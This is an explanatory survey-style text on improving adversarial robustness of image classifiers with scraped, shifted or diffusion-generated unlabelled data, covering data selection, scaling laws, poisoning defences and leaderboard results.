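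This is not accurate enough for a yes-or-no filter. If the classifier let through 6% of the irrelevant pictures, it would keep about 4 million of them. Ranking by confidence and keeping only the top 50,000 pictures per class is much stricter. Still, many of the pictures selected as frogs or deer showed something else, and Carmon and colleagues estimated that 90–95% of the final pool was relevant. They chose not to improve the classifier, partly because other applications would also have to cope with some irrelevant data.

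Carmon and colleagues treated a picture as a near-copy if its Euclidean distance from a test picture was below 2,000 on the 0-to-255 scale. That is a difference of 36 per brightness value when spread evenly over all 3,072 values. The rule removed 17% of the collection. Most of the removed pictures were probably not copies, since two plain pictures of similar brightness can easily be that close. The researchers checked by eye that pictures beyond the cutoff were clearly different, so the rule errs towards removing too many pictures.

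Uesato and colleagues removed far fewer pictures. They compared GIST descriptors, which summarise a picture's layout, instead of raw brightness values. Their keyword filter then left about 2 million pictures, including 1 million of dogs and only about 50,000 of deer or frogs. They kept a picture only if an ordinary ten-class network gave the class of its search word a probability above 0.5. From these, they took the 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 pictures per class about which the network was most confident, making pools of 100,000, 200,000 and 500,000.

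In the largest pool, some classes ran out of pictures, and Uesato and colleagues filled the gaps with random duplicates.

The ten-class network cannot mark a picture as irrelevant, because its ten probabilities add up to 1 even for a photograph of a spoon. A high probability is therefore weak evidence that a picture is relevant, and the rest of the evidence has to come from the search word.

### Mixing in irrelevant pictures

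To measure the effect of relevance, Carmon and colleagues kept their pool at 500,000 images but replaced part of it with random pictures from Tiny Images, which rarely show a CIFAR-10 class. They trained a smaller network, Wide ResNet 40-2, on each mixture and compared it with one trained on CIFAR-10 alone, which had 81.3% natural and 52.1% robust accuracy.

The gain in robust accuracy grew almost steadily with the fraction of relevant data, then levelled off when that fraction reached about 80%. Half-relevant data still brought a noticeable gain. Entirely random pictures barely helped adversarial training but did not hurt it. Stability training, the version with random noise and certificates, was more sensitive and did worse than its baseline when none or only 20% of the pool was relevant.

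The levelling off at 80% agrees roughly with the Gaussian model, in which the number of inputs needed grows as $1/\alpha^2$ for a relevant fraction $\alpha$. By that rule, 500,000 pictures at 80% relevance are equivalent to 320,000 fully relevant ones, and at 50% they are equivalent to 125,000. Because the total is fixed, mixtures with more random pictures also have fewer relevant ones, so the experiment doesn't separate the harm done by irrelevant pictures from the loss of relevant ones.

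Uesato and colleagues tested how much the relevance of unlabelled data matters when labels are few. They repeated their experiment with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and 32,000 unlabelled pictures, but took the unlabelled pictures from their pool of 200,000 scraped pictures instead of from CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 48.6%, which is 5.5 points lower than with unlabelled CIFAR-10 pictures but 16 points higher than with the labels alone. The scraped pictures therefore gave about three quarters of the gain from the same number of CIFAR-10 pictures.

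### A larger pool that reduced accuracy

With all 50,000 labels, Uesato and colleagues trained the same 34-layer network on each of their three pools. The first row is the published TRADES network, which had no extra pictures:

| Extra pictures | Natural | 20 steps | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| 100,000 | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| 200,000 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
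| 500,000 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |

Increasing the unlabelled set from 200,000 to 500,000 images lowered robust accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack by more than 4 points, to below that of TRADES. Uesato and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger share of irrelevant images in the largest set.

The exact identity for adversarial risk helps show where the network got worse. Natural risk rose by 7.5 points, meaning that the network classified fewer pictures correctly, while boundary risk fell by 3.2 points. Among the pictures it did classify correctly, the attack could flip just under 38%, almost the same share as before. One would expect this pattern from pictures that teach the student a wrong idea of the classes.

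Carmon and colleagues, by contrast, improved both natural and robust accuracy with 500,000 images from the same collection. Both groups gave the labelled and unlabelled halves of the loss equal weight, so weighting can't explain the difference. Selection is a more likely cause. Carmon and colleagues could choose from 66 million candidates, while the keyword filter left Uesato and colleagues with 2 million. To get 50,000 images per class, Uesato and colleagues had to accept every frog or deer image above the threshold and then repeat some.

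But a lower relevant fraction alone doesn't seem to be enough, since Carmon and colleagues saw no loss in adversarial training even with entirely random pictures. The kind of irrelevant picture may matter more. A random picture of a spoon or a building has little in common with other pictures that get the same pseudo-label, so its label adds mostly noise. The irrelevant pictures in Uesato and colleagues' pool had passed two filters for a particular class, such as frogs, so they probably looked like that class to a classifier, and many of their labels may have been wrong in the same way. In the Gaussian model, too, irrelevant data does less harm when it lies halfway between the classes.

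The networks and losses also differed. The underfitting that Uesato and colleagues saw on their larger training sets may have lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 as well, but they report results for deeper networks only with the pool of 200,000. Training each group's network on the other group's pool would show how much of the difference is due to the data selection.

### How much more data helps

Uesato and colleagues enlarged their pool by going further down the confidence ranking, which lowers the average quality. Carmon and colleagues instead varied the amount of data by drawing nested random subsets of their 500,000 pictures, so the relevant fraction stayed the same.

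With 100,000 unlabelled pictures, the gain was about half of that with 500,000. Returns diminished even on a logarithmic scale, so multiplying the data by the same factor again added less. If that trend continued, another gain of 7 points would take a very large number of pictures.

Carmon and colleagues declined to extrapolate, for several reasons:

- With 40,000 extra pictures, the adversarially trained network was worse than the baseline. They suspect that their training settings, which they had not adjusted for each amount of data, were unsuitable for so few pictures.
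- Larger sets need more updates, and even with 500,000 pictures longer training might have helped.
- A larger network might be necessary to benefit from more data.
- Tiny Images doesn't contain many more than 500,000 relevant pictures, at least not in roughly equal numbers per class. A larger pool would therefore also be a less relevant one.

They conclude only that the benefit probably levels off around 500,000 pictures for their network, settings and computing budget, and that the limit should rise as robust training improves. The bad result at 40,000 also makes the early part of the curve unreliable. Small unlabelled sets can still help, since Uesato and colleagues gained a great deal from 32,000 unlabelled pictures when they had 4,000 labels.

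### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

Nobody can now repeat these experiments from the beginning with the official data. In the summer of 2020, the MIT researchers who built Tiny Images withdrew it after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that it contained racist and misogynistic labels and offensive pictures. The MIT researchers had taken the search words automatically from a dictionary database, and they judged the collection too large and its pictures too small to clean by hand. They asked others to stop using it and delete their copies.

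CIFAR-10 remains in use. Both groups had released their selected pictures and code, so anyone who has those files can still train the same networks, though the pictures come from a collection that its builders asked people to delete. Without the full collection, one can't test a better selection classifier, draw new random pictures for the mixing experiment or check for near-duplicates that the original filters missed. It is therefore harder than it was in 2019 to find out why the two pools of 500,000 pictures behaved so differently.

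Researchers who want comparable data have to scrape new images or generate them. Newly scraped images will usually match CIFAR-10 less closely than Tiny Images does, because CIFAR-10 was drawn from Tiny Images.

### Pictures from a shifted distribution

Deng and colleagues analyse such a mismatch in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*. In their model, the two labelled classes have centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and the unlabelled inputs come from two clouds with centres $\tilde\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu_2$. They measure the shift relative to the distance between the unlabelled clouds:

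$$d_\nu = \frac{\max\left\{\|\tilde\mu_1 - \mu_1\|,\ \|\tilde\mu_2 - \mu_2\|\right\}}{\|\tilde\mu_1 - \tilde\mu_2\|}.$$

If the labelled centres have $+1$ and $-1$ in every coordinate, and both clouds move by 0.4 in every coordinate, $d_\nu$ is 0.2.

Training follows the same two steps as in the Gaussian model, but with shifted unlabelled inputs. Suppose $d_\nu$ is below some constant no larger than ¼, and the noise is of order $d^{1/4}$. Then a fixed number of labels and about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d\,\log d$ shifted inputs are enough for an adversarial risk of at most 1% when the dimension $d$ is large. Apart from the logarithm, the number of unlabelled inputs grows at the same rate as without a shift. The clouds need not be Gaussian or equally common.

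For $d_\nu \ge \tfrac12$, a second theorem gives a worst-case adversarial risk of at least 49%. For example, the unlabelled clouds might be separated along a direction perpendicular to the one that separates the labelled classes. Learning to separate these clouds would give a student no information about the original task. The theorem doesn't mean that every shift of this size is harmful, and neither result covers the range between ¼ and ½. Computing $d_\nu$ for photographs also requires knowing the class centres in a suitable representation.

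Deng and colleagues also state that shifted data can be better than data from the original distribution. In their example, the labelled centres have $\pm2\epsilon$ in every coordinate and the shifted centres have $\pm\epsilon$. Both pairs lie along the same line, so with enough data the two students are almost the same linear classifier, and both adversarial risks approach zero. The formulas for the Gaussian model imply that, for the same number of inputs, the shifted data should give a noisier estimate of the direction because its centres are closer together. The paper also reports the advantage in a simulation, but it is hard to explain and is weak evidence that shifted data would be better for photographs.

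A further theorem uses unlabelled data without pseudo-labels. Suppose the class centres differ in only $m$ of the $d$ coordinates, and the shifted clouds differ in the same $m$ coordinates but by different amounts. The learner can use the unlabelled inputs to identify which coordinates matter and ignore the rest. The number of labels needed then grows roughly as $\sqrt m$ instead of $\sqrt d$. With $d = 100{,}000$ and $m = 1{,}000$, the learner needs about a tenth as many labels. Deng and colleagues compare this to cats and dogs, where eyes and ears matter for both but with different weights.

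#### Experiments with shifted pictures

To test the idea on photographs, Deng and colleagues built Cheap-10, a set of 500,000 pictures that they collected in a few hours by searching Bing for words related to the CIFAR-10 classes. A network trained on CIFAR-10 agreed with the Cheap-10 labels on only 68% of the pictures. The team then followed the robust self-training recipe with a Wide ResNet 28-10.

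The student reached 58.8% robust accuracy under a 40-step attack, 4.7 points above Carmon and colleagues' early-stopped network of the same size. The same number of selected Tiny Images pictures gave a gain of 8.4 points under a similar attack. A quick search thus provided more than half of that gain without a classifier to select the pictures.

On SVHN, Deng and colleagues created the shift themselves by adding Gaussian noise to the extra pictures. Robust accuracy stayed above the baseline at all four noise levels, but the gain shrank as the noise increased. This shift is mild because the noise doesn't change which digit a picture shows.

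Research on ordinary accuracy gives more reason for caution. *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning in Open Environments* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods for unlabelled data that contain unknown classes, lack some input features or come from another distribution, such as cartoons instead of photographs. In all three cases, accuracy can drop sharply, and studies have repeatedly found that semi-supervised methods can do worse than training on the labelled data alone.

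According to one recent theory, failure under a distribution shift has three causes: the pseudo-labels are biased, the weights on individual examples are too restricted, and one model has to both label the shifted data and classify the target data. The proposed remedy is to adapt a separate predictor to each distribution. Robust self-training already uses separate networks for labelling and classification, but its teacher learns only from the target distribution, so its labels for shifted images can still be biased.

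Other methods discard suspicious examples or give them less weight. Some use pictures from unknown classes only to learn general visual features, which doesn't require guessing the pictures' labels. Guo and colleagues say it is still an open question when mismatched data help and when they harm. They recommend measuring accuracy over the whole range of mismatch, including the worst case, as Carmon and colleagues did with their mixtures.

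### Tampering with unlabelled data

Anyone who can publish pictures on the web can deliberately add some to a scraped collection. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that such an attacker can influence the pseudo-labels without access to the labelling process. By controlling 0.1% of the unlabelled data, or 500 pictures in a pool of 500,000, the attacker could make a trained network give a particular test picture a label of their choice.

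Among the seven semi-supervised methods he tested, those with higher ordinary accuracy were easier to manipulate, so better training is unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

A backdoor is a broader kind of manipulation, in which the network behaves normally except on pictures that contain a certain pattern, to which it assigns the label the attacker chose. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) reports that poisoning 0.2% of the training data was enough to install a backdoor, even when the attacker knew neither the data distribution nor the network design.

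Having people inspect every picture is the obvious defence, but it removes most of the saving from not labelling them. Carlini found that existing defences against poisoning were poorly suited to unlabelled data. He proposed two that remove suspected poisoned examples, one of which monitors how the network's predictions change during training. In his experiments, this monitoring separated poisoned from clean examples very well, though he describes the defences overall as only a partial remedy. The backdoor attack of 2022 also evaded the best defences of its time, and its developers concluded that real applications cannot rely on uninspected data. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (2024) proposes a defence for the case in which the attacker controls only unlabelled data.

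These experiments did not involve adversarially trained students, so the risk for robust self-training is uncertain. Its ordinary teacher learns only from labelled pictures, so the unlabelled pool cannot change its predictions. The methods for very few labels are more vulnerable to tampering, because their teacher is trained on the unlabelled pool with FixMatch, which Carlini attacked. Adversarial training offers no obvious protection in either case, because the student learns a corrupted label for the whole ball around the picture.

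## Generated images as unlabelled data

After Tiny Images was withdrawn, researchers turned to image generators for extra images. They train a generator on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images that the classifier uses, then sample as many new images as they like. This avoids most of the filtering that a scraped collection needs, and nobody on the web can add poisoned images to the training set. But the generator learns only from images the classifier already trains on, so it is not obvious why training on its output should help.

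### From a training set to a million new pictures

The most successful generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers take a training picture $x_0$ and mix it with random noise $\eta \sim N(0, I)$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\eta.$$

The number $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ increases, so the last $x_t$ is almost pure noise. A network learns to predict $\eta$ from $x_t$ and $t$, with squared error as its loss. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time.

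Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, added such pictures to adversarial training in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and a generator on the labelled training set.
2. Sample pictures from the generator and give each one the classifier's label.
3. Train a new network adversarially on batches that mix original and generated pictures in a fixed proportion.

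Using generated images as unlabelled data is robust self-training with a generator in place of Tiny Images. Without generated images, ten Wide ResNet 28-10 networks had an average robust accuracy of 54.4%. Adding a million images from DDPM, an early diffusion model, raised the average to 60.7%. Training on the generated images alone also gave better results than training on just the 50,000 originals.

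### What a generator can add without new data

In the Gaussian model, a generator trained on the labelled data adds no information about the class centre $\mu$. Suppose a learner averages ten labelled inputs to estimate $\mu$, then samples new inputs from two clouds centred on that estimate and its negative. A student that averages these new inputs gets the same estimate back, so in the running example its adversarial risk stays at 84%. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues is more general, since it holds for any learner that trains a generator first. It does not apply when the learner has real unlabelled inputs, because these contain new information about $\mu$. Generated inputs can help only a learner that has not made full use of its training set.

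Adversarial training seems to be such a learner, since it fits its training pictures almost perfectly but fails on half of the test pictures. Gowal and colleagues suggest that it needs varied extra pictures that complement the training set instead of repeating it. They tested this by comparing 10,000 pictures from each source with equally large samples of training and test pictures. For each picture, they found the nearest neighbour in the feature space of Inception, an ordinary image classifier. A perfect generator's pictures would have a third of their neighbours in each of the three sets.

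Mixup, a standard augmentation that blends pairs of training pictures, failed this test, with 90% of its neighbours in the training set. The generators did better. The table also gives the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the overall distribution of features in generated and real pictures and is lower when they are more alike. The last column is the robust accuracy after training with a million pictures from each source:

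| Source of extra pictures | FID | Nearest neighbour also generated | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.4% |
| One Gaussian per class | 117.6 | 99.7% | 55.4% |
| VDVAE | 26.4 | 75.9% | 55.5% |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 70.2% | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 44.7% | 58.2% |
| DDPM | 3.2 | 41.5% | 60.7% |

StyleGAN2 has a slightly better FID than DDPM, but training on its images gives less robustness. Its images have somewhat more neighbours in the training set than in the test set, which Gowal and colleagues interpret as slight memorisation.

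The Gaussian row is the most surprising. Its pictures are coloured blurs, drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the 5,000 training pictures of each class, and they still add about one point when 80% of each batch consists of original pictures. To explain this, Gowal and colleagues give three conditions that are sufficient for a network of unlimited capacity to become as robust as if it had trained on the true distribution with true labels:

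- The classifier that supplies the labels is right on every realistic picture.
- The generator never produces an adversarial example for that classifier close to a realistic picture.
- Every kind of realistic picture has some chance of appearing.

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, also from 2021, gives an earlier version of the same conditions. A blurry image is far from any photograph, so its label cannot conflict with the correct labels of images near one, and a large enough network can fit both. A smaller network must use part of its capacity to fit the blurry images, so the generator's distribution needs to match the real one closely.

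An experiment by Gowal and colleagues supports the role of capacity. They treated BigGAN's output as the real distribution and trained models on a mixture of 99% blurs and 1% BigGAN pictures. A Wide ResNet 70-16 was 17 points more robust on new BigGAN pictures than the much smaller ResNet-18.

*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) investigates when robustness on synthetic pictures carries over to real ones. A simple argument shows why the distance between the two distributions matters. Suppose one can pair random real pictures with random generated pictures of the same class so that, with probability $1-\kappa$, no brightness value differs by more than $r$. Then

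$$R_{\text{adv}}^{\text{real}}(f;\,\epsilon) \le R_{\text{adv}}^{\text{generated}}(f;\,\epsilon + r) + \kappa,$$

because the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the real picture lies inside the ball of radius $\epsilon + r$ around its partner. This guarantees nothing about a generator that has merely memorised its training set, since most new pictures would then have no close partner.

The benefit of generated images can depend heavily on the generator's own training data. On TinyImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) raised robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4% by adding a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet. With a generator trained on all of ImageNet, robust accuracy reached 31.3%. That generator had learned from images outside the training set, so the 31.3% result is closer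 to adding collected data than to the CIFAR-10 experiments.

### Labels from a classifier or from the generator

Gowal and colleagues use unconditional generators, which produce images without taking a class label as input. A classifier with 95.7% natural accuracy then labels the images, so this is pseudo-labelling in the strict sense.

The method again tolerates many wrong labels. With a labelling classifier that was only 74.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, the student's robust accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.2%. Errors on about a quarter of the pictures therefore removed roughly 40% of the gain from generated data. The larger Wide ResNet 70-16 fell from 63.6% to 59.8%, losing almost 60% of its gain.

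Wang and colleagues used a class-conditional generator, which generates an image of a requested class, so no model has to guess the label. The label can still be wrong if the image doesn't look like that class. For sets of one million images, they therefore generated five million, scored them with an ordinary classifier and kept the highest-scoring 20% of each class. They did not filter larger sets.

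Wang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of labels, using the same diffusion model design (EDM, published in 2022). With a million images, class-conditional generation gave 91.1% natural and 63.4% robust accuracy, while unconditional generation with labels from a classifier gave 89.8% and 62.5%. The conditional images also had a slightly better FID, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. When they made the conditional images worse by using fewer denoising steps, natural accuracy was still 1.2 points higher than with the best unconditional images, even though the conditional images had a worse FID (2.5 compared with 2.0).

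Neither approach reduces the number of labels needed in these experiments, because the classifier and the conditional generator both train on all 50,000 labelled images. The generated images replace inputs that would otherwise have to be collected. An unconditional generator could in principle train on unlabelled images, and then only the classifier that labels the generated images would need labelled data.

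### From 66% to 74% robust accuracy

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest result with generated data. They followed the training recipe of Wang and colleagues but used more images, from EDM and two newer generators, PFGM++ and a version of diffusion called discriminator guidance (DG). The paper does not describe how the images were labelled, but the EDM images have the same FID scores as Wang's class-conditional ones, so each label is probably the class the generator was given.

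The table gives the best CIFAR-10 network from each group, tested with AutoAttack at 8/255. Training compute is in FLOPs, the number of basic arithmetic operations. The first two figures come from applying the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues, explained below, to the published settings:

| | Gowal and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Bartoldson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | DDPM | EDM | EDM, PFGM++, DG |
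| Labels | Classifier | Requested class | Probably requested class |
| Generated pictures | 100 million | 50 million | 300 million |
| Network | Wide ResNet 70-16 | Wide ResNet 70-16 | Wide ResNet 94-16 |
| Training compute | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁰ | over 10²¹ |
| Natural accuracy | 88.7% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Robust accuracy | 66.1% | 70.7% | 73.7% |

Gowal's 66.1% is slightly above the 65.9% that the same network design had reached with collected extra pictures in 2020.

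The first two networks have the same design and processed the same number of images in training, so the 4.6-point difference comes mainly from the generator, the labels and smaller changes to the recipe. Adversarial risk is the sum of natural and boundary risk, and almost all of the difference is in natural risk, which fell by 4.5 points while boundary risk stayed at 22.6%. The third network had more compute, and its boundary risk fell by 2.6 points while its natural risk fell by only 0.4. Better images and labels seem to have reduced mainly natural risk, and larger scale mainly boundary risk, but two comparisons are too few to establish a rule.

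#### How many pictures are enough

Wang and colleagues varied the number of generated pictures for a Wide ResNet 28-10 while keeping the length of training fixed. "Best" is the robust accuracy with early stopping:

| Generated pictures | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

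Robust overfitting disappears at about 500,000 generated images, and adding more brings only small gains. With 20 million images, training six times as long raised robust accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%. Without generated images, doubling the training time lowered robust accuracy with early stopping by more than a point. Much of the value of a very large set therefore comes from making long training useful.

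Generated images help less on some other datasets. On ImageNet, where the attack radius is 4/255, Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.9 points, from 44.4% to 45.3%.

### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far more compute could take this approach. They trained eight sizes of network, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated pictures of seven different qualities. Almost every picture appeared only once in a training run. They then fitted a formula for the test loss $L$, which is the TRADES loss under a 40-step attack. With $N$ for the number of weights, $D$ for the number of training pictures and $q$ for the FID, it can be written as

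$$L = \frac{A}{N^{s}} + \frac{B\,(1+q)^{u}}{D^{v}} + E\,(1+q)^{w}.$$

The first term falls as the network grows, and the second falls as the training set grows. The third is a floor that neither can lower. The capital letters and the exponents are constants the researchers fitted to their training runs. Image quality affects both the benefit of more data and the height of the floor. The fitted floor is 0.56 with PFGM++ images, which have an FID of 1.76, and 0.48 for a perfect generator, which would have an FID of zero.

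Training compute is close to $7822\,ND$. The corresponding estimate for language models is $6ND$, but there $D$ counts words or parts of words, and a picture takes far more computation than a word. The attack also makes each update about nine times as expensive as in ordinary training. Minimising $L$ for a fixed amount of compute gives the best split between network size and data:

$$N \propto \text{compute}^{0.48}, \qquad D \propto \text{compute}^{0.52}.$$

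Ten times the compute should therefore go into a network about 3.0 times as large and 3.3 times as many pictures.

By this rule, the network of Wang and colleagues was too large for its compute budget. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by using the same compute to train a Wide ResNet 82-8, which has less than a third as many weights, on more images. It reached 71.6% robust accuracy, 0.9 points more than the larger network. Another network trained entirely on generated images reached 71.7%, so training the classifier hardly requires the original images, although the generators depend on them.

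#### The predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues convert the loss to accuracy and predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, even with a perfect generator. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, roughly a billion times what their best network used. That much computation would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024.

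The practical conclusion that relying on scale alone takes a very large amount of compute is better supported than the exact ceiling. The largest runs behind the fit used about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, so the prediction extends more than nine powers of ten beyond the data. The formula is also built with a floor on the loss. When Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a plain power law without a floor, it gave a loss of 0.50 for PFGM++ images at $10^{25}$ FLOPs, which is below the main formula's floor of 0.56.

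#### Attacked pictures that people misread

To check whether a ceiling near 90% is plausible, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack defeated their best network. Three team members labelled the attacked versions and then the originals. They got about 64% of the attacked images right on average and did much better on the originals, so CIFAR-10's low resolution can't be the only reason for their mistakes. If people labelled all the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

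GPT-4, a language model that accepts pictures, also labelled the attacked versions. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had created what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. In the others, no object was clearly recognisable. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

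Adversarial risk counts a changed prediction as an error because it assumes the correct label stays the same throughout the perturbation ball. At a radius of 8/255, this assumption seems to fail for about 7% of the test set when the attack targets a very robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training also create images that no longer match their labels, which would be the kind of label noise that Dong and colleagues describe.

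Three labellers from the research team are a small sample, and the agreement between their 90.5% and the predicted ceiling could be a coincidence. That agreement also depends on the assumption about the 7,371 pictures that nobody checked.

### Generated images on the leaderboard

RobustBench treats generated images differently from collected ones. In a partial, undated copy of its CIFAR-10 table on the page *Initial Query*, a network trained on 100 million synthetic images has no mark for extra data, while the network of Carmon and colleagues, in 32nd place, has one. All six networks in places 28 to 33 used additional images; four used collected images and two used generated ones. Counting only the marked entries would therefore underestimate how many networks depend on more than the original training set.

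In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues set a CIFAR-10 record with a network that reached 73.7% robust accuracy, almost three points above the previous record. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, report that the best semi-supervised adversarial training method on the leaderboard uses a few hundred million generated images.

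### Training on fewer pictures

Pictures on this scale are expensive to make as well as to train on. On a single A100 graphics processor, Ghosh and colleagues generated about 71 DDPM pictures per second. A million took 3.9 hours, and 100 million would take 16 days. They propose to keep only a small part of the extra data, chosen near the boundaries between classes, where a small perturbation is most likely to change the label. Their best selection method, LCS-KM, works as follows:

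1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled pictures. Self-training needs this teacher anyway.
2. Run every extra picture through the teacher and record its embedding.
3. Group the embeddings into clusters with $k$-means, which places a set of centres so that the total squared distance from each embedding to its nearest centre is small.
4. For each picture, find the distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ to the nearest and second-nearest centres, and compute $d_2 - d_1$.
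5. Select pictures with the smallest differences, then add others from further away to avoid overfitting to the boundary.
6. Train the student adversarially on the labelled pictures and this selection.

An image at distances 3.0 and 3.2 from its two nearest cluster centres is a good candidate, because the difference of 0.2 places it near the boundary between the clusters. An image at distances 1.0 and 5.0 is well inside its cluster. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the best mixture had 40% of its images near a boundary.

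Carmon and colleagues did almost the opposite, keeping the pictures that their classifier labelled most confidently. But the two rules have different purposes. Carmon's group used confidence to help find relevant pictures in Tiny Images, while Ghosh and colleagues start from the 500,000 pictures that Carmon's group kept.

The table gives their AutoAttack results and training times, which exclude the time to generate the pictures. The CIFAR-10 network is a Wide ResNet 28-10:

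| Extra pictures used | CIFAR-10, collected | CIFAR-10, generated | SVHN, collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2%, 10.7 h | 49.2%, 10.7 h | 68.3%, 2.6 h |
| 10%, LCS-KM | 55.3%, 14.8 h | 55.8%, 15.3 h | 75.2%, 3.9 h |
| 20%, random | 54.2%, 14.3 h | 54.2%, 14.3 h | 73.2%, 3.3 h |
| 20%, LCS-KM | 57.8%, 14.8 h | 57.2%, 15.3 h | 75.1%, 3.9 h |
| All | 58.6%, 28.5 h | 58.4%, 57.1 h | 75.3%, 8.4 h |

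On SVHN, a tenth of the extra images works practically as well as all of them. On CIFAR-10, using only a fifth lowers robust accuracy by about one point, and using only a tenth lowers it by about three. Half a million collected images and a million generated ones gave nearly the same robust accuracy, but natural accuracy was four points higher with the collected images.

The baseline without extra images is weak. Gowal's networks of the same size reached 54.4% with a better recipe. If the gain on CIFAR-10 is measured from 54.4%, the best 10% of the collected images would keep only about 20% of it, and the best 20% would keep about 80%.

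Selecting pictures saves time because training needs fewer passes. Each pass uses 50,000 pictures whatever the size of the pool, so a smaller pool does not make a pass faster. Robust accuracy peaked after about 100 passes with a selection, 200 with all the collected pictures and 400 with all the generated ones. Ghosh and colleagues also stopped the full runs after 100 passes. Training on all the collected pictures then gave 57.6% robust accuracy, compared with 57.8% for the selected fifth, so stopping early would have saved almost as much time without any selection. Selection did help with generated pictures, giving 57.2% compared with 55.9% for the full set.

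Their second method, LCG-KM, avoids generating pictures only to discard them. It clusters the embeddings of the labelled pictures and then fine-tunes the diffusion model with the loss

$$L_{\text{diffusion}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[d_2 - d_1\right],$$

where the distances belong to the partly denoised picture. The penalty shifts the generator towards pictures near a boundary. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes, and generating 200,000 pictures took another 46. Including generation, the whole process took 15.7 hours, compared with 19.1 for selection from a million pictures and 61.0 for training on all of them. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.4%, about the same as with selection.

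Ghosh and colleagues also tried the selection method on chest X-rays for COVID-19, with about 680 labelled training images. Robust accuracy was 56% with a selected tenth of the unlabelled X-rays, 53% with a random tenth and 58% with all of them. The test set has only about 170 images, so each figure has a standard error of nearly four percentage points and the differences could be due to chance.

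A diffusion model can also help without generating more training images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that the internal representations of diffusion models are partly robust. Training a classifier to align its own representations with them consistently improved adversarial training across the datasets and settings tested.
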